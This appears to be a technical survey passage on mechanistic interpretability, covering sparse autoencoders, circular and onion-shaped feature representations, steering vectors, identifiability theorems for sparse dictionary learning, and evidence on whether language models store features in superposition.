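An SAE can describe a circle by placing latents around it like tiles. Two latents at right angles would span the plane, but nearly every point would then need both, and the sparsity penalty discourages that. Suppose n latents are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1. A point exactly on a latent needs a total strength of 1. A point halfway between two neighbours needs both of them, with a total of

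$$\frac{1}{\cos(\pi/n)}.$$

This is 1.41 for four latents, 1.05 for ten and 1.01 for twenty. Adding latents always lowers the L1 penalty, but the reductions soon become very small.

In Haiku, ten latents from a dictionary of 10 million covered the character counts. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. For most counts, two were active together. Together the ten latents reconstructed the curve closely, but none of them represents "the number of characters so far", so you could easily miss a latent's role if you looked at it alone. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on open models, reports latents with similar hill-shaped responses and finds that automatic labels often missed these latents' role in counting.

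Gurnee and colleagues treat the latents and the curve as two valid descriptions of one object. The description in latents is much longer, because it turns a single rotation of the curve into a table of connections between "count" latents and "width" latents. They call this extra length a "complexity tax". Yet they probably wouldn't have found the curve without the latents. They had started with one-dimensional probes and made little progress, partly because they were probing for the wrong quantities.

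Dictionaries of different sizes tiled this curve in much the same way, apart from some extra latents for particular line widths. So one worry about dictionary size, that a larger dictionary will divide a curve ever more finely, doesn't always hold.

### When strength changes the meaning

In all these cases, a longer vector still means more of the same thing. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found networks where it means something else. They trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single running vector, to repeat up to nine random tokens drawn from 30 symbols. The smallest networks used the same direction for a token wherever it occurred, and marked its position by size:

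$$h \approx s_1 e(x_1) + s_2 e(x_2) + \dots, \qquad s_1 \gg s_2 \gg \dots$$

Here $e(x_j)$ is the vector for the token in position j. With scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the sequence "b, a, b" becomes 1.01 e(b) + 0.1 e(a). The e(b) term is the largest, so the network outputs b. It then takes b as its next input and subtracts e(b). This leaves 0.1 e(a) + 0.01 e(b), where the e(a) term is the largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next.

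They tested it by trying to change one stored token and checking whether the network's output changed to match. The table gives the share of successful edits, with one row for each assumed code.

| Assumed code | m = 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| A separate subspace for each pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
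| Position marked by size | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Edits based on size also work in the wide networks, so their success doesn't prove that a network uses only size. Stronger evidence comes from the two smallest networks, where edits based on subspaces worked at most 1% of the time, even though the networks still repeated at least 95% of sequences correctly. In the networks with 64 dimensions, even a nonlinear probe couldn't decode the whole sequence in one step.

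The onion representation needs only 30 directions, instead of one for each of the 270 combinations of token and position. But it suits only tasks in which the network reads items back in a fixed order, and wider networks learned separate subspaces instead. Csordás and colleagues suspect that large language models are under similar pressure to compress, but they didn't test any.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reports experiments on steering common language models. Researchers often steer a model by adding a fixed vector to its activations, for example to make its answers more negative. Hewitt used gradient descent to learn a single vector and four coefficients, so that adding the vector scaled by each coefficient steered the model towards a different task. If a vector's direction determined its meaning and its length only the intensity, larger coefficients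 would have produced more of the same behaviour. Hewitt also learned two vectors that each steered the model towards their own task, but whose sum steered it towards an unrelated third task.

### What linearity requires

These results count against different claims. Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the original statement of the linear representation hypothesis had combined two ideas. The first is that each feature is one-dimensional. The second, which Olah considers much deeper, is that features add up and scale with their intensity. The second idea doesn't limit a feature to one dimension.

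The circles satisfy this version. In place of one direction times one strength, each feature j contributes a short list of coordinates $f_j$ times a table $V_j$ with one column for each:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j V_j f_j(x).$$

Engels and colleagues propose a superposition hypothesis of this form, with many sparse, irreducible features in planes or other small subspaces that are nearly at right angles. They agree that their circles are linear in Olah's sense. Scaling also explains the cone, since distance from its tip gives the strength and the angle gives the day. For a fixed day, the feature is an ordinary direction, so a probe for "Tuesday" still works. But every angle between Tuesday and Wednesday is an equally good direction, so there is no natural list of directions for dictionary learning to recover.

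The onion representation only partly contradicts this version, because its contributions are still added together. But multiplying the contribution of the last b in "b, a, b" by 100 gives the contribution of the first b, so changing a contribution's strength can change which position it represents.

Hewitt's vectors are harder to judge, because the hypothesis is about how a network stores its own features, and a vector learned by gradient descent needn't be one of them. A small example shows how this could matter. Suppose features A and B have directions at right angles. A later layer produces behaviour A when the reading of A exceeds 1, but switches to behaviour B alone when the reading of B exceeds 1. Now take

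$$v = w_A + \tfrac12 w_B .$$

Adding 1.5v gives readings of 1.5 and 0.75, and the network does A. Adding 3v gives 3 and 1.5, and it does B. The same vector produces two behaviours at different strengths, although both features are stored linearly and only the later layer has a threshold. Similarly, two vectors that each contain a little of a third feature could push that feature over its threshold only when added together. Hewitt's vectors may work differently, but the steering results alone can't rule out this kind of explanation.

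Hewitt anticipates this objection but doesn't accept it, arguing that vectors from SAEs, or from averaging activations over examples, are no more obviously the network's own, and that vectors learned by gradient descent steer better. Hewitt asks anyone who wants to exclude the learned vectors to define "natural" precisely and show that the definition avoids the counterexamples, which seems fair. A first step could be to check whether ordinary text ever moves the activations along v by the amounts Hewitt used. Whichever side is right about storage, you can't assume that doubling a steering vector doubles its effect, or that adding two vectors combines their effects.

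Steering also works better for some behaviours than for others. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found it more effective when the activation differences in the training examples pointed in similar directions, and unreliable when the target behaviour had no coherent direction. This fits the claim that some concepts are linear, which Smith (2024) calls the weak form of the hypothesis in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. The strong form, that all concepts are linear, is false for trained networks in general, because the small recurrent networks are counterexamples. It remains open for large language models, and Hewitt argues only against relying on it. Smith also separates linearity from interpretability, since a network could represent every concept cleanly in a format more complicated than directions. The onion is an example, because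 anyone who knows the scales can recover each token and its position.

### How common such features are

Engels and colleagues found few multidimensional features that they could interpret, and they don't know why. There may not be many. Their clustering may also have missed some, and they may have failed to recognize others. Most may need more than two dimensions, while their scores cover only two at a time. The scores are also purely statistical, so a high score doesn't show that the model uses the feature's shape.

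The best-documented examples are all quantities with a natural order or cycle, such as dates, colours, character counts and line widths. In these cases researchers could sort the activations by a known variable, such as the date or the count, so it's hard to tell whether curves are specific to such quantities or just easier to find in them. A property such as "this text is French" has no obvious order or cycle, and a single direction may be enough to describe it. For less familiar concepts, a curve that nobody has thought to plot would show up in a dictionary only as a group of related latents. Gurnee and colleagues identified their curve by hand, and they call for methods that would find such shapes automatically.

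## The view that activations alone do not fix the right set of features

Searching activations for directions or curves can only find the right features if the activations are better evidence for those features than for any other set. Sometimes two different sets of features produce exactly the same activations, and then no method that uses only activations can tell which set is right, however much data is available. Whether this happens depends on what you assume about the features.

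### The rotation problem

Take a layer with m = 2 and two features whose strengths are independent and follow the standard normal (Gaussian) distribution. The probability density of the pair is

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(f_1^2+f_2^2)/2},$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. The cloud of points is round, so it looks the same after any rotation. For example, the mixtures

$$g_1 = \frac{f_1+f_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad g_2 = \frac{f_2-f_1}{\sqrt2}$$

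are also independent and standard normal. If A is the rotation that turns f into g, then

$$h = Wf = (WA^\top)\,g .$$

The columns of $WA^\top$ therefore describe the activations exactly as well as the columns of $W$. If the two features are "this text is French" and "this text is a question", you can't determine from the activations whether the layer stores these properties or their 45-degree mixtures.

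### Independent factors and nonlinear mixing

A nonlinear map can create the same problem for distributions that are not round. Independent component analysis (ICA) is a method for recovering independent sources, such as the voices of several speakers, from measurements that mix them. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence is generally not enough to identify the sources if the mixing can be nonlinear.

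You can turn any two continuous measurements, however closely related, into independent quantities. Let $u_1$ be the share of the data whose first value is below $x_1$. Among data points with the same first value, let $u_2$ be the share whose second value is below $x_2$. Both are uniform between 0 and 1, and knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Starting with the second measurement generally gives a different independent pair.

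Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that a wrong set of factors can mix all of the true ones. Any two or more independent factors z with a probability density can be replaced, in infinitely many ways, with new factors that have the same joint distribution, even though every new factor depends on every old one.

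The proof reduces the general case to the Gaussian one. Let F turn each factor into a uniform variable using that factor's own cumulative distribution, and let Φ be the cumulative distribution of a standard normal. The new factors are

$$z' = F^{-1}\Big(\Phi\big(A\,\Phi^{-1}(F(z))\big)\Big),$$

where A is a rotation with no zero entries. The inner steps make the factors Gaussian, A mixes them without changing their distribution, and the outer steps restore the original distribution.

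Suppose both factors are uniform between 0 and 1, and A is the 45-degree rotation from above. Then z = (0.9, 0.5) becomes (0.818, 0.182), and z = (0.9, 0.9) becomes (0.965, 0.500), so changing only the second factor changes both new factors. If one process turns z into images, another can produce the same images from z′ by first converting z′ back to z. A representation that separates the factors of one process mixes those of the other. As *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out, even infinite data don't help tell the two processes apart.

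The theorem covers arbitrary ways of generating data. Locatello and colleagues conclude that a method needs built-in assumptions about which solutions to prefer, and that the data must match those assumptions. The linear representation hypothesis is one such assumption. Unless the features are Gaussian, the map from z to z′ is nonlinear, so an h that is a weighted sum of the original features is generally not a weighted sum of the new ones. The hypothesis therefore excludes most of these counterexamples, but only for networks in which it is true.

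### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues also tested how well label-free methods work in practice. They trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders on seven sets of simple images with known factors, such as an object's shape and position. They compared six methods, each with its own penalty to encourage separate factors, and ran each method at six penalty strengths with 50 random seeds.

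The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in how well the models separated the factors. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest, so a run with poor settings and a good seed often beat one with good settings and a bad seed.

Lucky runs also couldn't be reliably recognized without labels, because reconstruction error and other label-free scores didn't track disentanglement consistently. Reusing the best settings from a labelled dataset helped somewhat. With the same data and disentanglement score but a new seed, these settings did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the score was different too.

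The theorem concerns perfect knowledge of the data's distribution, so it doesn't prove that the seeds had to matter here, where some of the networks may have trained badly. Still, the results look like what we would expect if many solutions achieve about the same loss.

### What can make the answer unique

Comon proved in 1994 that linear ICA can recover independent sources from linear mixtures if the sources are not Gaussian. For example, two independent uniform variables fill a square, and rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond. At the tip of the diamond, where one new coordinate reaches its maximum, the other must be zero. The new coordinates therefore aren't independent, so ICA can reject the rotated axes. The theorem assumes no more sources than measurements, so it doesn't cover the case of more features than dimensions.

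Extra information about the inputs can also help. In the Gaussian example, if two inputs are known to differ in only one factor, the difference between their activations gives that factor's direction. Locatello and colleagues suggest using inputs grouped in this way, data that change over time, or a learner that can act on its surroundings. Researchers can write pairs of texts that differ in one property, but this method finds directions only for properties they already have in mind.

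Being able to choose the inputs is another advantage. According to Shi and colleagues, Liu (2026) proved that one can recover the directions $v_i$ in a function of the form

$$\sum_i \sigma_i(\langle v_i, x\rangle)$$

from noisy answers to chosen queries x, even if there are more directions than dimensions. Many MLP blocks have this form, but there the $v_i$ are the input weights of the neurons, which anyone who has the model can already read. The result would identify the neurons rather than the features stored across them.

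### Why sparsity fixes the directions

The rotation problem does not apply to sparse features, because an input with few active features lies in a low-dimensional subspace. If only one feature is active at a time, the activations lie on d lines, and the directions are visible in the data. If two are active, each pair of features spans a plane. The plane for features 1 and 2 and the plane for features 1 and 3 meet only along $w_1$ if the three directions are linearly independent. Even if the active strengths are Gaussian and the points in each plane form a round cloud, the intersections between planes determine the lines.

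*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) turned this into a theorem. It assumes that every activation vector is exactly Wf, with at most k active features. It also assumes, as the earlier guarantees for a known dictionary did, that no two different choices of f with at most k active features give the same activation vector. The data must include at least k + 1 samples for every set of k features, with randomly drawn strengths. Then, with probability one, any d directions that can reconstruct every sample using at most k of them are the columns of W, up to order, sign and scale.

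The proof for k = 1 is short and uses one sample along each feature direction. Another dictionary must reconstruct each $w_i$ from a single entry, so some entry is parallel to it. No entry can be parallel to two features, because $w_i$ and $w_j$ would then be parallel to each other, and inputs with different active features could produce the same activations. With d features and d entries, each entry matches exactly one feature. For larger k, Hillar and Sommer show that the other dictionary must reproduce the same subspaces, and then recover successively smaller intersections of those subspaces until only lines remain.

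The theorem places no other restriction on the rival dictionary, and it doesn't require independent features. But the number of samples is enormous:

$$N = (k+1)\binom{d}{k}.$$

For 4,096 features with 20 active, the formula gives about 1.5 × 10⁵⁵ as a sufficient number of samples. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors. Computer experiments suggest that far fewer samples than the formula gives can be enough, but the guarantee does not cover those smaller numbers.

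The theorem also does not provide a way to find the dictionary. A training method can get stuck before it reaches a solution that satisfies the conditions.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, relaxed several of the conditions. If each activation vector contains a small, bounded amount of noise, the error in the recovered directions grows at most in proportion to the noise. The data no longer need to include every combination of features, only a suitable collection of active sets in which, for each feature, the sets that contain it have no other feature in common. For example, if the features are arranged in a circle, the $d$ sets of $k$ neighbouring features are enough. However, each of these sets needs more than $(k-1)\binom{d}{k}$ samples, so the total is still too large to collect in practice.

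Their theorem even allows a dictionary that is too large. If it has n entries and each feature belongs to r of the chosen sets, the number of features it is guaranteed to recover is

$$d-(r-1)(n-d),$$

provided that n(r − 1) < dr. For k above 1, the best case is r = 2, which guarantees 2d − n features. A dictionary 10% too large then recovers at least 90% of them, but one twice the true size has no guarantee at all. This is a problem for SAEs, because nobody knows d and researchers often make n many times larger than m to be safe.

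All these theorems assume that the network's features are sparsely active. Enough data could show which dictionary is the sparsest, but not that the network's own features form that dictionary.

### What an SAE's loss leaves open

Even when a unique sparse dictionary exists, another dictionary may give an SAE a lower loss. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* for an SAE without biases or an L1 penalty, whose encoder and decoder share directions. They assumed that features are independent and equally common. If the overlapping directions form the opposite pairs or polygons of the toy models, and the dictionary has at least d entries, then the true directions minimize the loss.

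But an SAE with the right directions can still give the wrong strengths. In one of their examples, feature 1 has its own dimension, and features 2 and 3 have opposite directions:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad f=(0.5,\;1.0,\;0.8),\qquad h=(0.5,\;0.2).$$

The SAE returns (0.5, 0.2, 0). Feature 2 was the strongest and now looks weaker than feature 1, while feature 3 has vanished.

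The loss doesn't prevent this. If the SAE has the true directions and returns strengths a, its reconstruction error is W(f − a). Training minimizes the squared length of this error, but recovering the features would require making f − a itself small. Here f − a = (0, 0.8, 0.8), which W maps to zero, so the reconstruction is perfect even though two of the three strengths are badly wrong.

As p goes to zero, almost every input with any active feature has only one, and this error disappears. Assuming that no two feature directions overlap positively, Cui and colleagues prove that in this limit the true dictionary is the only optimum for an SAE with exactly d latents, apart from the order of the latents.

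That last condition is very restrictive, because at most 2m directions in m dimensions can satisfy it. If we remove one direction's component from all the others, their overlaps with each other stay zero or negative, at most one of them disappears (the exact opposite), and the rest fit in m − 1 dimensions. Repeating this removes at most two directions per dimension. For GPT-2 small's residual stream, with m = 768, the uniqueness theorem could therefore cover at most 1,536 features. The condition also excludes positively overlapping directions, such as those that Prieto and colleagues found for related words.

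An SAE with more latents than there are features has more freedom. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, considered SAEs along with two relatives: transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input, and crosscoders, which reconstruct several layers together. They worked with a simplified loss that counts only inputs with one active feature. For an SAE with encoder E, decoder D and sparse activation function σ, this loss is zero exactly when

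$$w_j = D\,\sigma(Ew_j) \quad\text{for every feature } j.$$

When n is larger than d, these equations generally have many solutions. In one example with four features, the loss was nearly zero but none of the learned directions matched a true one.

For example, two features might lie along the axes of a plane while a ReLU SAE has four latents along the diagonals, (±1, ±1)/√2, with the same directions in its encoder and decoder. Since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, each pair of opposite latents preserves the input's component along its diagonal. The SAE therefore reconstructs every point in the plane exactly, even though no latent lies along either feature.

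In the diagonal solution, an input with only feature 1 active, at strength 1, activates two latents at 0.71 each. The L1 penalty is lower for latents along the axes, because the total activation is 1 rather than 1.41. A TopK SAE limited to one active latent per input couldn't use the diagonal solution, but one that allows more latents than there are active features could. So the non-uniqueness result mainly shows that good reconstruction isn't evidence of correct features, and that the sparsity constraint has to select them.

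Training can also stop at a solution that isn't optimal. Suppose one latent responds to both features on the axes, while a second latent never activates. Tang and colleagues show that changing only the encoder or only the decoder then brings no improvement, as long as the same features keep activating the same latents. Many other ways of grouping features lead to similar suboptimal solutions. Resetting inactive latents, which Bricken and colleagues did for practical reasons, can move training out of such solutions, and it lowered the final loss of an SAE trained on Llama 3.1 8B.

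Recovery often works much better than the worst case. Tang and colleagues tested dictionaries of 16,000 latents on 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions. Each feature was active on about 1% of inputs. They counted a feature as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with that of the best-matching latent.

| Method | Features recovered | Average similarity of the best match |
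|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0% | 0.205 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0% | 0.237 |
| TopK SAE | 84.9% | 0.983 |
| Transcoder | 23.6% | 0.838 |
| Crosscoder | 56.4% | 0.940 |

The JumpReLU SAE sets any latent below a learned threshold to zero. For comparison, the best match among 16,000 random directions in this space would have a similarity of about 0.15, so the ReLU SAE learned almost nothing. It may have failed partly because of how it was tuned, since all the SAEs saw the same kind of data. The simplified theory also doesn't cover this test, because it assumes one active feature at a time and the test has about ten.

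Tang and colleagues then fixed some latents near known feature directions, a method they call feature anchoring. This raised the TopK SAE's recovery of the remaining features to 87.6%. Anchoring is a form of labelling, so someone must supply correct directions. For real image embeddings, the researchers used the average embedding of each labelled class, which may not be a direction the network uses.

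### A training method with a guarantee

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) designed an SAE training method that provably recovers every feature under suitable conditions. They model the data in the familiar way, as sparse, non-negative features in superposition. Their example is a sentence about a muddy footprint and a broken window, where a language model has to combine both concepts to predict the word "burglary".

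The method controls how often each latent activates instead of penalizing activity. It lowers a latent's bias if the latent is active on too many inputs and raises the bias if the latent is almost never active. Meanwhile, ordinary gradient descent adjusts the directions. A latent that responds to few inputs can specialize in one feature, provided it doesn't become so inactive that it stops learning.

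Unlike Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem, this result covers the training process as well as the solution. But the proof applies to a simplified version of the method and to data generated by the paper's model. For real models, the paper uses an extended version that divides the latents into groups, each with half the target frequency of the previous one, because some concepts are much rarer than others. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, this version reconstructed activations about as well as a TopK SAE and gave more consistent latents across seeds. This consistency is encouraging, though a method could also make the same mistake with every seed.

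### From data to features in three steps

In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) try to combine these results into one argument. First, a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues shows that some classifiers learn a linear transformation of the factors behind their data. Second, sparse coding undoes the transformation and recovers the factors. Third, since nobody knows the true factors, interpretability tests check whether the recovered ones are right.

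The first step would explain why linear representations arise, and Klindt and colleagues give some evidence for it. In an image model, the representation of a picture with an elephant and a pink ball was close to the sum of the representations of separate pictures of the elephant and the ball. The pattern held in ten further examples but didn't appear in the raw pixels.

However, the theorems for the first two steps make incompatible assumptions, as Klindt and colleagues acknowledge. The classifier theorem assumes as many dimensions as factors (m = d), dense factors that lie on a sphere, and a classifier that reaches the global minimum of its loss. Superposition requires m to be smaller than d, and sparse coding requires most factors to be zero. So the two theorems don't yet combine into a proof that sparse coding recovers the factors behind a real network's data.

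The third step assumes that a true feature is easier to interpret than any mixture of true features. This seems plausible for "elephant" compared with "elephant or ball". But "dog" and "animal" are both easy to interpret, so we can't use an interpretability score to determine which one the network stores. The tests also depend on context. A person asked to find the odd one out among "apple", "orange" and "android" would pick "android" if they were thinking of fruit, but "orange" if they were thinking of operating systems.

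### Checking the assumptions against language models

Shi and colleagues sensibly suggest that a recovery theorem applies to a trained model only if the theorem's assumptions hold or a further result covers the ways they fail.

The features of text are clearly not independent, so linear ICA and the guarantee of Cui and colleagues don't apply. The sparse dictionary theorems don't assume independence, but they do require varied combinations of features. Hillar and Sommer require every combination of k features, which would include impossible ones, such as a text written entirely in French and also entirely in Japanese. The weaker condition of Garfinkle and Hillar avoids this but requires vast numbers of samples with the same active features.

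Sparsity is plausible, but nobody has measured the true k of a language model. A TopK SAE with 32 active latents doesn't measure it, because its designers chose that number. The limit in which almost every input has at most one active feature seems unrealistic for text, where a single token can belong to a French question about a dog.

Noise is less of an obstacle in principle, because Garfinkle and Hillar allow for it. However, the error must stay within their bound for every sample, and that bound depends on properties of the unknown W. SAEs leave part of each activation vector unexplained, and this part may contain features the dictionary missed as well as random noise.

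Many concepts are represented linearly, but not all. Circular features, such as those for the days of the week, are an exception, and they also bring back the rotation problem, because one could identify the circle's plane from the data but no special pair of axes within it.

So none of the guarantees applies to a trained language model as it stands. The theorem of Garfinkle and Hillar comes closest because it allows noise, dependent features and some error in the dictionary's size. But no realistic dataset meets its sample requirement, and it doesn't ensure that training will find the solution. The guarantees give sufficient conditions, so a dictionary that doesn't meet them may still be correct, but anyone who claims that it is correct needs evidence beyond its sparsity and reconstruction error.

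## Do trained networks store more features than they have dimensions?

The recovery theorems for superposition assume that a layer holds more features than it has dimensions. Researchers don't have a list of a trained network's features, so they have relied on indirect evidence for this assumption. The evidence differs for word embeddings, the residual stream and MLP neurons.

### Word senses in 300 dimensions

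A word such as "tie" has several meanings but only one vector in a standard word embedding. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2018) argued that this vector is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate senses would have had. To test this, they merged pairs of unrelated words in the training text into single artificial words. The vector of an artificial word was close to a weighted sum of the two original vectors.

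They then learned a dictionary of about 2,000 directions for 300-dimensional word embeddings, and rebuilt each word's vector from at most five of those directions. The directions for "tie" included one for clothing, one for football scores and one for wiring.

Arora, Li and colleagues chose the size of the dictionary and the limit of five themselves, so their results don't establish superposition, even though having nearly seven directions per dimension and only a few active at once looks very much like it. The merging test doesn't establish it either, because it shows that senses add up, which they would also do if there were only 300 of them, all at right angles.

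### Loss and width

If interference between features causes much of a language model's error, a wider model should have less error. When a model represents many more features than its m dimensions, the reasoning behind the Welch bound implies that squared overlaps average about 1/m at best, so doubling the width should halve the squared interference. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found that the loss of toy networks with strong superposition falls as 1/m for many distributions of feature frequencies. For families of open language models, they fitted an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, which means that doubling the width leaves 53% of the width-dependent loss, compared with the predicted 50%.

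That is a close match, but networks without superposition could produce it too. Suppose a network stores the m most common features and drops the rest, and that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as $i^{-a}$. The total frequency of the dropped features is then proportional to

$$\sum_{i>m} i^{-a} \approx \frac{m^{1-a}}{a-1},$$

which gives an exponent of 0.91 if a is 1.91. For words, a is close to 1, and the loss would then fall much more slowly. So the fit favours superposition if features are distributed roughly as words are, but nobody has measured how they are distributed. Wider models are usually deeper as well, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of width.

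Liu, Liu and Gore also looked for overlap directly. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and found that the vectors a model uses to score possible next tokens overlap. But this overlap is certain before training begins, because designers choose the vocabulary, which typically has tens of thousands of tokens for a few thousand dimensions.

A model also needs very few dimensions to store tokens if it has to pick out only one at a time. You could place 50,000 token vectors of equal length around a circle in a plane. If the activation vector points along one of them, that token gets the highest score, so two dimensions are enough with exact arithmetic. Superposition is difficult only when several features are active together. Token vectors might also be combinations of features such as "plural", "capitalized" and "French", with few enough features to fit in the available dimensions.

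### Connections that only add noise

Overlap in the residual stream also affects the connections that pass through it. Let $e_i$ be the vector that token i writes into the stream and $v_j$ the vector that reads out the score of token j. The direct effect of token i on that score is $\langle v_j, e_i\rangle$, which researchers call a virtual weight because the network never stores it separately. If there are more tokens than dimensions, training can't set all these weights independently. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) showed in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that some virtual weights in toy networks end up large even though they do nothing useful. They call these interference weights.

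In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found interference weights in a one-layer transformer language model trained on ordinary text and code. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream 256 numbers wide. The direct path from the current token to the next therefore has 16.8 million virtual weights, all computed from two tables that together hold 2.1 million numbers.

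One of their examples is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" along the direct path favours "utions", a token that never follows "IN" anywhere in the training data. This weight can only make predictions worse, but it does little damage because other paths outweigh it.

Turner and colleagues measured each weight's effectiveness, which is how much the model's output changes without it, and its helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises without it. They extended the analysis to attention and to the MLP, which they replaced with a transcoder, and obtained about 331 million virtual weights. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3. The vast majority of the most effective weights were helpful, and within each type of connection the best of them had at least ten times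 the effect of any harmful one. Weights of intermediate effectiveness were a mix of helpful and harmful.

This is better evidence than the overlap of token vectors, because it shows that overlap makes a real model's predictions worse. It also needs no learned dictionary, at least for the direct path, where every connection is between known tokens. Some of the harm may come from incomplete training, since the loss was still falling when training stopped, but 2.1 million numbers cannot set 16.8 million weights independently, however long the model trains.

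It is less clear how many separate computations the model is compressing. In a random sample, nearly half of the virtual weights were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.4% of the weights, or about 8 million, which is more than the model's 2.9 million parameters. The number of helpful weights can exceed the number of parameters without the model storing that many separate connections, because a single rule can produce a huge number of helpful weights. For example, if 1,000 upper-case tokens all make 1,000 upper-case tokens more likely, this takes one direction in the stream but gives a million virtual weights. Turner and colleagues suspect that the same model would need far fewer weights if described in better units than tokens and transcoder latents.

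### Compound words and shared neurons

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) used to be the standard evidence for superposition in MLP neurons. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues looked for more than 100 properties of text in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each property, they trained linear classifiers that could use only a few neurons. In the middle layers, one neuron was often enough to detect a broad property such as "this is Python code". In early layers, the models represented compound words such as "social security" with combinations of neurons, each of which also responded to many unrelated phrases.

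Such a code can work if the other phrases that activate each neuron are different. Suppose three neurons all fire at strength 1 for "social security", and each also fires for 100 other phrases that don't activate the other two. Their sum is 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for any other phrase, so a later neuron with a threshold of 2 can detect "social security".

Gurnee and colleagues also looked at the weights. Toy networks in superposition have large input weights and negative biases, and the same pattern in trained models suggested that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses much more superposition than the rest. In larger models, classifiers needed fewer neurons on average, as you would expect if features share neurons because neurons are scarce. But only some properties gained a dedicated neuron. Others split into finer properties, and many didn't change.

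The compound-word results show that some neurons help represent many phrases, but not that a layer holds more readable phrases than it has neurons. There are far more possible phrases than neurons, but a model may distinguish only some of them. The newer studies of neurons' outputs also found much less mixing than people had assumed in 2023.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to put a number on it. They train an SAE on a layer and compute each latent's share $s_i$ of all the activation in a sample. The number of "effective features" is then

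$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i s_i \ln s_i\Big).$$

If n latents have equal shares, F is n. An F above m would mean the layer is in superposition. In toy models, the measure correlated at 0.94 with the known answer. Networks trained on algorithmic tasks stayed at or below one effective feature per neuron. In the small language model Pythia-70M, the number of effective features per neuron peaked in the early MLPs, where Gurnee and colleagues had also found the most superposition.

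The measure gives very little weight to rare features, which are the ones most likely to share dimensions. Suppose 1,000 common latents account for 99% of the activation and 9,000 rare ones account for the other 1%, with equal shares within each group. F is then about 1,080, although there are 10,000 latents. F also depends on the SAE, and spurious latents in the dictionary could make it too high.

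Researchers had also suggested that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that fool a network. If so, training against such examples should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues found that this training sometimes increased the number of effective features while making the network more robust, so vulnerability isn't a reliable sign of superposition.

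### Computing with too few neurons

A layer can hold many features without computing any of them, so some researchers have asked whether networks can also learn to compute more functions than they have neurons. Elhage and colleagues' absolute-value network learned to do so when its features were rare enough. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to output $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of 100 inputs. The obvious solution gives 50 of the inputs a neuron each and ignores the other 50. The trained network achieved a lower loss than this solution, so it seemed to be computing more than 50 ReLUs.

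Bhagat and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. The network first writes its inputs into a residual stream along fixed random directions, which are not exactly at right angles. Each input therefore leaks slightly into the outputs of the others, and the neurons can reduce the loss by cancelling some of this leakage. The network's advantage over the obvious solution grew with the amount of leakage and disappeared when there was none. So the neurons were mostly cancelling leakage created by the setup rather than computing extra ReLUs.

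This removes one example, though the absolute-value network remains. It also shows that the loss can be misleading, because a network with a lower loss than one neuron per function would allow may be using its neurons for something else. This would be much harder to notice in a language model.

### A crowded stream and uncrowded neurons

In well-trained networks near full capacity, Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons. A network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything. Linsefors gives four reasons for this expectation.

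The first is that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. As a rough calculation, suppose a stream with m = 768 stores 10,000 features along random directions, and 20 are active at strength 1. The interference on any one reading is typically about √(20/768), or 0.16. If a reading above 0.5 counts as "present", about ten absent features will pass by chance, compared with the 20 that are active. If crowded neurons added as much interference again, false detections would rise to about 140.

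Second, the residual stream needs compression much more, because the neurons of every layer write into it. Third, a network could use error correction to reduce the noise, as the theoretical constructions for deep networks do, but Linsefors thinks this probably isn't worth it because the extra neurons could be computing something else.

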